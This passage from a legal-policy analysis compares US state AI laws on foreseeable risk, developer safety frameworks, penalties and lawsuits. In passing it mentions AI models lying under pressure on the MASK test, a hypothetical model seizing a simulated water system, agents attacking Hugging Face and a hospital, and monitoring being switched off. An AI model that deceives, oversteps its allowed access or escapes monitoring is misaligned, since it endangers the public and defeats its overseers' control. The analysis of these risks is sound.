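The companies used different questions, so the table doesn't show that xAI's models were safer. But anyone with xAI's test results could have checked whether the company kept its promise. If a model had answered 60 of the 1,000 questions, xAI would have missed its target.

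The 2026 version contains no such number. xAI promises to keep risks "acceptable" and says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but it doesn't describe any tiers. The sentence about risk tiers appears word for word in OpenAI's framework, which was published a month earlier and does describe its tiers.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, and xAI's new document doesn't explain why the company removed the numbers. The change gives the attorney general less to enforce, because it is much harder to prove that a company exceeded an "acceptable" risk than that it answered 60 questions instead of 49. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic had expected SB 53 to prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments.

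Numerical thresholds can also seem more rigorous than they are. xAI's 2025 threshold for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's normal answers with its answers under pressure to lie. The limit was clear, but a model that lies 49% of the time under pressure would meet it, and such a model isn't obviously under control. A good threshold has to be measurable and connected to the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

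### What outside researchers have found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates companies' safety practices, found that all five companies had published fuller frameworks but that these "have weak teeth". It criticized some of the frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. It described Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and noted that the company had committed to third-party audits.

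Meta names its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk as the people who decide on releases, while Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's April update, describes the update as an improvement overall but calls the new governance section thin and criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment.

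The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February 2026, before most of these updates, also found that frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It added that outsiders had done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because information was scarce and no standard audit existed.

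None of these weaknesses necessarily violates SB 53, which lets developers choose their thresholds and expressly allows tiers. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Developers can reasonably cite this subjectivity when asked for exact probabilities, but it is a poor reason to avoid outside review, which is most useful for subjective judgments.

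Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI denied a watchdog's February allegation that its release of GPT-5.3-Codex violated SB 53. OpenAI said the relevant wording in its *Preparedness Framework* was ambiguous. Companies that write their own rules can reduce such disputes with clearer wording, but this also makes the rules easier to enforce against them.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules and company frameworks, found that the state proposals closest to existing industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. This makes the frameworks imperfect evidence of what a reasonable developer would foresee. A court can fairly infer that a danger is foreseeable if all five companies test for it, but they may all omit a test because they have learned from, or copied, one another. For example, xAI's definitions of its CBRN and manipulation risks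 match Google DeepMind's almost word for word. Courts have long been willing to find a whole industry careless, so a developer could not safely rely on the defense that its competitors missed the same risk.

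## What if a law uses intent, effect or unreasonable risk instead?

A legislature can regulate harmful AI without basing the law on what a company should have foreseen. Texas's law depends on the company's intent, while an Illinois employment law depends on the AI's effect on people. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 against "unreasonable" risks, but the governor vetoed it. Legislators in Virginia and New York copied Colorado's foreseeable-risk wording in bills that have not become law.

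### Intent in Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". Under the act, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate".

A company therefore doesn't have to look for bias in advance. If a Dallas employer's program rejects twice as many women as men, the attorney general needs further evidence, such as an email from a manager asking for fewer women.

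The outcome is less clear if the employer learns about the gap and keeps using the program. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state hiring preference for veterans that kept many women out of good jobs. It held that intentional discrimination means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not "in spite of" it. If Texas courts borrowed that test, an employer would not violate HB 149 by knowingly keeping a biased program to save time. Federal employment law, which does cover disparate impact, would still apply.

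The main advantage of an intent rule is certainty. A company knows whether it is trying to exclude people, and it doesn't have to predict which disparities a court will find unlawful. It also has less reason to adjust scores by race or sex. Part of the federal government's complaint about Colorado's 2024 Act was that it gave companies a reason to make such adjustments.

An intent rule is poorly suited to AI discrimination, which usually arises when systems copy patterns in their data. The Texas Legislature's analysis of HB 149 mentions testimony that unchecked systems may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias, and an intent rule doesn't cover inadvertent bias. The bill also prohibits only discrimination that already violates state or federal law. It mostly adds a way for the attorney general to pursue developers, who are often not the employer or lender that older laws regulate.

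Some of HB 149's text seems to come from a more ambitious bill. Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be...Texas* reports that a broader proposal, HB 1709, died in committee before its sponsor introduced a "heavily watered-down" version. HB 149 still creates a presumption that a company used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", although nothing in the chapter requires reasonable care. One of its purposes is to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks". Here, unlike in California's phrase, "and" joins two groups of risks, so the purpose covers both. Texas courts must interpret the Act broadly to promote its purposes, but they could hardly use that instruction to remove an express requirement of intent.

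### Effect in Illinois

Under Illinois's *Public Act 103-0804* (HB 3773), an employer commits a civil rights violation if it uses AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" based on a protected characteristic. The act is separate from the state's frontier law and has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers recruitment, hiring, promotion and dismissal, and generally applies to any business with at least one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year.

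In SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, a collection of legal commentary, the law firm Mayer Brown reads the rule as depending on the outcome, not intent. The rule doesn't mention foreseeability either. In the earlier example of the mislabeled column, a rejected woman's attorney could rely on the results without arguing about how generally to describe the risk.

The law requires employers to tell people that they are using AI, but doesn't require them to test it. In practice, an employer has a reason to look for any disparity it can measure, because not knowing about one is no excuse. Some disparities will be hard to measure, because the state's protected characteristics include marital status and an unfavorable military discharge, which few employers record for every applicant. An employer can safely ignore a risk that never harms anyone. For example, nobody suffers discrimination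 if an employer tries out a badly biased program on old applications and then discards it.

Illinois also forbids employers to use zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes". The word "proxy" suggests that the zip code must stand in for something like race, so an employer that uses it only to estimate commuting time could argue that the ban doesn't apply. But the general rule would still apply if the commuting scores had the effect of unlawfully excluding Black applicants.

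The law also has a drafting problem, because it protects "employees" and its definition of that word mentions applicants for apprenticeships but not ordinary job applicants. A court would probably protect ordinary applicants anyway, since a rule about recruitment and hiring would otherwise accomplish very little.

An effect rule is attractive because an applicant loses the same job whether or not anyone could have predicted the fault. Hindsight bias also matters less when a court doesn't have to decide what was foreseeable. But the rule can hold the wrong company responsible. A restaurant owner who buys a scheduling and hiring program can't inspect its training data, yet the AI clause makes the owner responsible and doesn't mention the developer. The owner might argue that "discrimination" excludes differences justified by the needs of the job, as federal law does, but the clause doesn't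 address this.

### Unreasonable risk in California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". New York's abandoned deployment ban later used much the same test. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which made the list more open than the one in SB 53. At first, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some expensive modifications of them.

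SB 1047 explicitly required a developer to assess, before release, whether its model was "reasonably capable" of causing a critical harm, and to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer also had to consider what the model might do after someone else modified it, for example by removing its safeguards. A court deciding whether the developer had used reasonable care could consider the "quality and rigor" of its investigation, so a developer that ran one easy test and found nothing would have had a weak defense.

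Under SB 1047, a developer could have set aside dangers from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It could also have accepted some remaining risk, because a risk is normally unreasonable only if it is too large given the benefits and the burden of reducing it. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi defended the bill by pointing out that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and that nobody would have had to prevent every harm.

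The release ban itself did not mention care, however, so read literally, it would have applied to a developer that took every sensible precaution and still failed to notice an unreasonable risk. There was also no accepted figure for what counts as unreasonable. Judges can compare a truck driver's conduct with that of thousands of other drivers, but they have no such experience with AI-assisted nerve agents. The bill's great strength was that, unlike SB 53, it would have kept a model off the market if its developer knew the model was too dangerous.

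Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main complaint in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, which might give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialized models were just as dangerous. He also thought it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, but he did not object to the words "unreasonable risk". He mentioned that he had recently signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks", and asked for regulation based on evidence.

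A year later the governor signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and adds one for revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls that law "much narrower than its predecessor". The absence of a release ban probably explains his signature better than the thresholds do.

Supporters of SB 1047 thought Newsom was asking for evidence that might come too late. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund warned that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly" and called the veto a gamble with public safety. Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe. Still, a law that covers only established dangers will do little about the first disaster of its kind, which is a good reason for a frontier law to cover foreseeable dangers too.

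### The bills that copied Colorado

For a while, Colorado's wording looked likely to spread. MultiState's *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination* reports that a group of legislators from nearly every state, led by Connecticut senator James Maroney, planned to introduce similar bills in at least a dozen states in 2025. Maroney's bill had passed the Connecticut Senate in 2024 but stalled in the House after the governor threatened a veto, according to MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* (2025).

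The Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), or HB 2094, required developers and deployers to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". The bill did not always copy this wording carefully. One clause required developers to disclose "known or reasonably known limitations", which is hard to interpret. Another covered measures against foreseeable risks "that the developer knows" arise from the system, which seems to require both foreseeability and knowledge. A few lines later, the bill returned to "known or reasonably foreseeable". A court would have had to decide whether the legislature intended three different standards or had drafted two of the clauses incorrectly.

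Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 on March 24, 2025, and the House upheld the veto on April 2, according to Plural Policy. He objected to the burden on startups and small firms without large legal departments, and pointed to existing laws on discrimination and privacy (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*, 2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had asked for a veto on similar grounds. None of these objections was specifically about foreseeability.

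Consumer advocates also opposed the bill. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) argues that loopholes would have made the bill almost meaningless. One likely example is that the bill covered an AI recommendation only if it was the "principal basis" for a decision. The bill defined this as a decision made without human review or without meaningful human consideration. An employer could have tried to escape the duty of care by having a recruiter look over each score.

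The New York State Senate's *New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act* (2025), S1962, copies Colorado's duty more accurately but makes the presumption of reasonable care harder to earn by also requiring an audit from an independent firm on the attorney general's list. The bill's definition of the audit requires tests for disparate impact on "employees", even though the bill also covers loans, housing and insurance. A bank could apparently earn the presumption for its lending program without an audit of how that program treats borrowers.

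BillTrack50's *NY S01962* shows that the bill was last sent back to committee, on January 7, 2026. The legislature ended its regular session in early June, according to LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators*. If the bill doesn't pass by the end of December, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Four risks under six wordings

These wordings often lead to the same result, so it helps to try them on particular cases. Imagine four risks:

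- An employer tests a video-interview program and finds that it gives lower scores to people who stutter.
- Published studies show that software of this type often misunderstands people with certain foreign accents. The employer has never tested for this.
- During an evaluation, a frontier model takes control of a simulated city water system without human help.
- Two companies' AI agents work properly on their own but could react to each other in a way that nobody has ever described, and shut down a hospital's computers.

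The table shows when each wording would cover each risk. It ignores the subject of each statute, since the Texas and Illinois discrimination rules don't apply to water systems.

| Wording | Stutter: found in testing | Accent: in the literature, never tested | Water system: shown in an evaluation | Agents: never described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Only if someone at the company knew of the research | Yes | No |
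| Known or reasonably foreseeable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Foreseeable and material | If significant enough | If significant enough | Yes | Probably not |
| Unreasonable | If a repair is worth its cost | If testing and repair are worth their cost | Unless safeguards reduce the risk enough | Probably not |
| Intent | Only if the company wants this result | Only if the company wants this result | Only if the company wants an attack | No |
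| Effect | Once an applicant suffers discrimination | Once an applicant suffers discrimination | Once an attack causes harm | Once the hospital suffers harm |

The wordings differ most on the accent problem. A reasonable company that sells or uses interview software would follow the main research on it, so the risk is foreseeable. The risk is known if any of the company's engineers has read the studies at work. A rule limited to known risks would therefore require less of a competitor whose engineers read no research.

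The word "material" can exclude a known risk, such as the stutter bias, if its effect is small enough. Suppose the program deducts half a point out of 100 for a stutter, and this never changes who gets the job. The company could fairly call the risk immaterial even though it knows about the bias, but it couldn't if the deduction were 15 points.

For the water system, safeguards affect "material" and "unreasonable" risk differently. Suppose the developer estimates a 1-in-100 yearly chance that someone will use the model for a deadly attack, and safeguards would lower this to 1 in 100,000. The risk without safeguards is foreseeable and material, so under SB 53's approach the developer has to assess it and explain how it applies mitigations. Under SB 1047, the developer could probably have released the model with the safeguards but not without them. The bill allowed for this by letting developers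 account for safeguards in their tests.

An intent rule would rarely apply to an attack on the water system, because ordinary developers don't want their models to carry one out. An effect rule would apply only after the attack. That may be acceptable when someone loses a job, because a court can award back pay. But a court can't reverse 50 deaths, and the developer may not have enough money to cover a billion-dollar loss. Effect rules are better suited to harms that are common and can be repaired individually.

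Only an effect rule clearly covers the two agents. Under a foreseeability rule, the attorney general would have to describe the risk broadly, for example as AI agents disrupting other computer systems.

### Who has a reason to test?

The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 Act will require developers to document only the risks and limitations they know about. A developer that tests its interview program and finds the stutter bias must warn its customers. A competitor whose program has the same bias, but who has no test results showing it, can honestly leave it out, and a customer comparing the two documents may well choose the competitor.

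Some invented numbers show how large this effect might be. Suppose a bias test costs $20,000 and has a 30% chance of finding a serious bias, in which case repairs and lost sales would cost the developer another $200,000. The expected cost of testing is:

$20,000 + 0.30 × $200,000 = $80,000

Under a known-only rule, the developer can avoid that cost by not testing, and it breaks no duty by doing so. Under a foreseeability rule, it remains responsible for a bias that it should have found. Assume that the attorney general would discover and prove half of these cases, that each would cost the developer $1 million, and that a developer that had tested and repaired its program would owe nothing. The expected cost of not testing is then:

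0.30 × 0.50 × $1,000,000 = $150,000

Testing is now cheaper. But if the attorney general would catch only one case in five, the expected cost of not testing falls to $60,000, and the developer again saves money by not testing. A foreseeability rule stops companies from using ignorance as a legal excuse, but it changes their behavior only if they expect someone to enforce it.

The known-only rule is still defensible. Complying with it costs little, and a short list of faults the developer has observed may be more useful to a hospital than 30 pages of theoretical ones. Colorado's older discrimination statutes may also give developers a reason to test. The rule is least effective with small developers that have little reputation to protect and don't expect to be sued.

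Texas tries to reward testing directly. Under HB 149, a court may not hold a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. This protection is an odd fit with an intent rule, because testing a system can hardly reveal what the company intended. It might help if a regional manager had secretly set a program to reject people over 50 and the company's own test exposed it. On the other hand, after a consumer complaint the attorney general can demand any performance metrics the company uses and any limitations it knows of, so a company that has measured nothing will have little to hand over.

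Under a pure effect rule like Illinois's, a test helps the employer only if it finds a problem that the employer then fixes. A careful test that misses the bias is no defense under the words of the clause. Connecticut softened this in a 2026 law. Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* explains that a court hearing a discrimination case may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, including its "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" and how the employer responded to the results. Proskauer sees this as an incentive to test and keep records. But because the employer's response counts, an employer that finds bias and does nothing may look worse than one that never tested. BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, notes that California has applied the same factors under its civil rights rules since October 2025.

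A legislature could order companies to test instead of relying on incentives. According to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026), neither Colorado's new Act nor Connecticut's law requires a bias audit or risk assessment for hiring. It also reports that California's privacy agency now requires businesses to assess risks before they use AI in hiring decisions. New York City was the first place in the country to regulate private employers' use of AI in hiring, and its law requires bias audits, but MultiState reports that few employers have complied and that no other jurisdiction has copied the law.

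## What must be proved against a company, and what can it be made to pay?

Only a state's attorney general can seek penalties under these five statutes, except for daily fines for missing registration filings in New York and Illinois. These are civil cases, so the attorney general would ordinarily have to prove each element by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that each is more likely true than not. A Colorado court applying the 2024 Act would have judged how careful a company was. Under the frontier laws, the attorney general mostly compares what a developer did with what it published or promised.

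### Proving a case in Colorado

Suppose the 2024 Act had taken effect and a hospital had scored job applicants with a biased program. To prove a breach of the duty of care, the attorney general would have had to show that the program was a substantial factor in hiring, that the risk of unlawful discrimination was known or reasonably foreseeable, and that the hospital failed to use reasonable care to protect applicants from it. In a case against the developer, the attorney general would also have had to show that the risk arose from the program's intended and contracted uses.

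The text that the Colorado General Assembly passed required companies to protect people from *risks* of discrimination, so proving a violation would not necessarily have required finding a victim. A company could have broken the duty by ignoring an obvious bias before anyone lost or was denied a job because of it.

A company with incomplete paperwork would have lost the presumption of reasonable care and committed a separate violation that was much easier to prove, so a sensible attorney general would have started with the missing documents.

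Under the 2026 Act, whether a developer took care is no longer at issue. To hold a developer liable for hiding a bias from its customers, the attorney general must prove that the developer sold or marketed the system for decisions of this kind, that the risk existed, and that the developer knew of it and left it out of its documentation. Knowledge will usually be the hardest of these to prove. Developers must keep, for at least three years, records that demonstrate compliance, including version histories and update notices. The Act doesn't specifically mention test results, which would often be the best evidence of what a developer knew.

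### Colorado's 60-day cure period

Before suing under the 2026 Act, the attorney general must send the company a notice of violation if he thinks it can still fix the problem, and give it 60 days to do so. A developer that omitted a known bias from its documentation could presumably cure the violation by sending its customers a corrected version, and the clause does not require it to compensate applicants whom the program has already rejected. The 2024 Act had no grace period, and its defense helped only companies that found their own violations.

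The attorney general can skip the 60-day cure period by showing that a company violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. This exception creates a problem for the duty to disclose known risks, because a developer can break that duty only if it knows of the risk. If that knowledge alone made the violation a knowing one, hardly any developer that hid a risk would get a chance to cure.

A more sensible reading is that the company must also have known it was leaving the risk out. A tester might record a bias in a bug report that the employee who writes the customer documentation never sees. The company knows of the risk through its tester, but the omission is an oversight, and 60 days to correct it seems fair. If a manager instead told that employee to delete a warning about the bias, the attorney general could sue at once.

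The Colorado General Assembly set the cure period to be repealed on January 1, 2030. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases he filed, how many cure periods he offered and how many companies failed to use them. Legislators will have two reports before the cure period ends.

### The violations in the frontier laws

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) penalizes four kinds of failure. The New York State Senate's text repeats all four, and the Illinois General Assembly added a fifth.

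| Violation | What the attorney general must prove | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or deficient document | The developer did not publish or send a required document, or left out required content | The developer's website; state filing records |
| False or misleading statement | The statement was about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework, and was materially false or misleading | The statement; internal records that contradict it |
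| Unreported incident | The event met the definition and the developer missed the deadline | Activity logs; staff messages |
| Breach of the developer's own framework | The framework contained a commitment that the developer did not keep | The framework; test records |
| Missed audit (Illinois only, from 2028) | The developer did not have an independent auditor carry out the yearly audit | No published audit report |

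Only large frontier developers can owe these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses of the three laws don't apply to them, even if they conceal an incident.

A document must be "compliant", so publishing something called a framework isn't enough. For example, xAI's June 2026 framework has no separate provision on internal use, so the California attorney general could argue that it is deficient. xAI could reply that its general procedures also apply to internal use, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as describing an approach to internal use.

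### Statements made in good faith

A false statement does not violate the frontier laws if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions are necessary. Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone make a certain toxin, and the announcement turns out to be wrong:

- If outside experts had tested the model thoroughly and found nothing, the exception should protect the developer.
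- If its executives sincerely believed the claim but nobody had tested the model, they acted in good faith but not reasonably, so the developer has no protection.
- If the published tests supported the claim but the chief executive had seen a secret result contradicting it, the developer did not act in good faith.

None of the three laws specifies who must prove good faith and reasonableness. Courts usually place that burden on the party relying on an exception, so the developer would probably have to produce the test records or other grounds for its claim.

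The exception covers only statements. A developer still breaks the law if it honestly misreads its own framework and skips a required test, or if it honestly but wrongly decides that an incident wasn't reportable. In New York and Illinois, though, its honest belief about the incident might affect when the deadline started. Good faith might also reduce the penalty, because the amount depends on how severe the violation was.

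### Can the state punish a missed risk indirectly?

Failing to notice a foreseeable risk is not itself a listed violation, so an attorney general would have to find one that resulted from that failure.

The rule on misleading statements offers the best chance. In the earlier example, a developer tested only in English whether its model would give nerve-agent instructions, and missed that it gave them in other languages. Suppose the developer's report says "the model refuses requests for nerve-agent instructions". That is true in English, but most readers would assume it was true in every language.

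The developer would then rely on the good-faith exception. To decide whether the general claim was reasonable, a court would have to consider whether a careful developer would have expected different results in other languages, which is nearly the same as asking whether the risk was foreseeable. Foreseeability could therefore determine whether the developer has a defense, even though it isn't an element of the violation.

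A developer can avoid the problem by writing "we tested only in English." The attorney general would have no false statement to challenge, but customers and researchers would learn about the gap in testing, which is what a disclosure law is supposed to achieve.

An attorney general could also rely on the developer's own promises. OpenAI's compliance framework covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", and the attorney general could argue that this is a promise to look for every such risk. OpenAI would answer that the phrase only describes what the document is about. That answer seems stronger unless another passage commits the company to a particular kind of search. A promise to "test for all foreseeable misuse" would be such a commitment, but a cautious lawyer would delete it before publication.

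The rule on deficient documents is less useful here because it would mainly apply to a framework that ignored an entire category, such as chemical weapons. The reporting rule does not punish careless testing. If the untested languages lead to a reportable incident, the developer meets its duty under that rule by telling the state on time.

A developer can therefore run a weak test, describe it accurately, keep all its promises and miss an obvious danger without owing a penalty under any of these laws. Someone injured as a result would have to rely on negligence law.

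### What the penalties add up to

Neither Colorado Act sets a dollar amount for penalties. Both make a violation a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows a civil penalty of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each consumer or transaction involved as a separate violation. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

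| State | Limit per violation | Limit for five violations |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| California | $1 million | $5 million |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million | $13 million |
| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | $13 million |

The New York and Illinois totals come from:

$1,000,000 + (4 × $3,000,000) = $13,000,000

Colorado's limit looks trivial in the table, but the number of violations can rise quickly. In the earlier example, the hospital's program rejected 300 of 400 job applicants. If the hospital failed to send any of the 300 the explanation that the 2026 Act requires, the maximum would be:

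300 × $20,000 = $6,000,000

That is six times what California can charge the largest AI company for a single violation.

Violations by the program's developer are harder to count. If the developer did not tell the hospital about a known risk, it could argue that there was only one transaction, the sale, and that it owes at most $20,000. The attorney general could argue that all 400 applicants were consumers involved in the violation, which would raise the limit to $8 million. The developer's argument seems somewhat better because its duty is to inform the hospital, but the word "involved" is broad enough to support either side.

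The frontier laws have no rule for counting violations. A developer that skips a promised test and then publishes a report claiming it ran the test has probably committed two violations. If the false report stays online for 90 days, it probably still counts as one false statement, because the legislatures did not make each day a separate violation. They did that only for registration filings in New York and Illinois, where a state agency can charge $1,000 a day after a hearing. At that rate, filing a year late would cost $365,000, plus any unpaid fees.

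The Act also doesn't settle what counts as a "subsequent" violation. If New York's attorney general sued over five violations at once, the developer might argue that the $3 million limit applies only to violations committed after a court has penalized the first. If a court agreed, the maximum penalty would be $5 million instead of $13 million.

Even $13 million would be only 2.6% of yearly revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and 0.026% for one with $50 billion. When Illinois's governor signed the law, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. That amount could be too small to deter a violation. If a promised test would cost $4 million, and skipping it might bring a $1 million penalty from each of the three states, a developer that cared only about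 money would skip the test.

Real companies also worry about bad publicity, lost customers and other lawsuits, and attorneys general have older powers that the frontier laws leave in place. California's Unfair Competition Law allows the attorney general to sue over any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. A court can order the company to stop and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled subscribers as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million. The law covers businesses of any size, so it might apply to a small frontier developer that concealed an incident. New York's attorney general can seek similar court orders against repeated or persistent fraud or illegality.

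### Enforcement to date

California is the only one of the three states whose frontier law is already in force, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, has concentrated on OpenAI. In August 2026 he announced a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. He subpoenaed the company at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The same week, he said that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

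Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the allegation.

The two parts of that allegation would need different proof under SB 53. Misleading the public about catastrophic risk is a listed violation, subject to the good-faith exception. Testing a model without adequate safeguards is a violation only if OpenAI had promised better ones in its framework. Older laws on unfair business practices or public nuisance may suit the testing claim better, because they do not depend on a developer's promises. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly, which goes beyond failing to foresee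 the danger.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and thereby violating SB 53. The first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation and called the wording of its *Preparedness Framework* ambiguous.

To win a penalty on that theory, the attorney general would first have to show that the *Preparedness Framework* was the document SB 53 required, which is plausible because OpenAI did not announce its separate compliance framework until May. The court would then have to interpret the ambiguous promise. Judges often read an unclear contract against the company that wrote it, which would favor the state, but they are also reluctant to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule. OpenAI has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt than a company facing a vague statute, because it wrote the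 rule and could have made it clearer. The good-faith exception would not help OpenAI, because it does not cover breaches of a framework.

The group's September complaint alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. That complaint would be easier to decide, because a court could compare the commitment with OpenAI's website without judging how dangerous the models were. Neither complaint appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

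New York is preparing to enforce its law from January 1, 2027. On November 17, 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also investigate potential harms and help develop policy. The unit was still hiring when James announced it, so its first cases may well concern plainly missing documents.

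### Can an injured person sue?

The Illinois and New York frontier laws expressly deny injured people a right to sue for violations of the laws themselves. Illinois legislators added that clause by amendment, according to the Daily Herald. Both Colorado Acts contain a similar clause. Colorado's 2026 Act also lets only the attorney general enforce its disclosure rules, so consumers cannot enforce them through the part of the Consumer Protection Act that normally lets people sue over deceptive trade practices.

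SB 53 does not expressly ban private lawsuits. It provides only that no one but the attorney general can recover its civil penalties. But in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that a person can sue under a statute only if the legislature intended to allow it. A court would find little sign in SB 53 that the legislature intended to let the public sue.

The legislature did give employees a way to sue. An employee with risk-related duties can ask for a court order if a developer retaliates against her for making a protected report, and she can recover her attorney's fees if she wins. She must first show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than usual, that it would have taken the same action anyway. The legislature wrote detailed rules for these suits and none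 for suits by injured members of the public, which is further evidence that it did not intend to allow suits by the public.

Californians may also have a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which sometimes lets private plaintiffs enforce a statute that gives them no right to sue. A plaintiff would have to show that she lost money or property because of the violation, and could recover only what the company had taken from her, not compensation for an injury. A business that paid for a model because of a false safety claim might qualify, but a person hurt in an attack probably would not.

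The main alternative is an ordinary negligence suit. All three frontier laws describe their duties as "cumulative" (Public.Law reproduces New York's clause), meaning that they add to a company's duties under other law rather than replace them. An injured person must still prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her injury. The statutes can supply evidence for that case.

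#### Using a violation to prove negligence

Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it violated a law, the violation caused the injury, the injury came from the kind of event the law was meant to prevent, and the victim belongs to the group the law was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

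Suppose a developer promises in its framework to monitor its model for use in cyberattacks, then switches the monitoring off to save money. An agent built on the model attacks a hospital, and three patients die. The developer has violated its framework, and the patients' families might prove that monitoring would have stopped the attack.

The third condition is harder to meet. SB 53 is about catastrophes, so the developer would argue that three deaths are not what the legislature meant to prevent. The families could answer that the law is aimed at unsupervised cyberattacks, and that it was only by luck that this one killed three people instead of 60. They could add that the law can require an incident report after a single injury. The developer would also argue that SB 53 doesn't set a standard of care, because the legislature's stated aim was "to create more transparency". That argument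 has some force, but it is weaker against a duty to follow a safety plan than against a duty to publish one.

A missing document will rarely satisfy the second condition. If a developer published its framework a month late, the delay almost certainly did not cause the attack. An injured person has a stronger argument if the developer failed to report an incident. In *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), a hospital treated a badly beaten baby and returned her to her abusers without reporting them, and they injured her again. The California Supreme Court allowed her to rely on the violation of the child-abuse reporting law, but only if she could prove that the doctor had actually recognized the abuse. Someone could make a similar argument if a developer recognized and concealed a reportable incident and the same weakness later led to her injury. She would have to show that a report would have led someone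 to fix the weakness in time.

New York's rule can favor the victim more. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), the state's highest court held that violating a safety statute without an excuse was negligence in itself, although the injured person still had to prove causation. The rule applies to state statutes that impose a specific duty, while violating a local ordinance or an agency's rule is only some evidence of negligence. A breach of the RAISE Act might therefore be stronger proof of negligence than a breach of a rule adopted by DIGIT, the new state office.

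This is less certain because some courts applying New York law have refused to treat a violation as negligence in itself when the legislature had left enforcement to a public agency. They reasoned that plaintiffs could otherwise avoid the ban on private suits. A court might still allow the violation as evidence of negligence, which would be consistent with both the ban and the clause preserving existing remedies.

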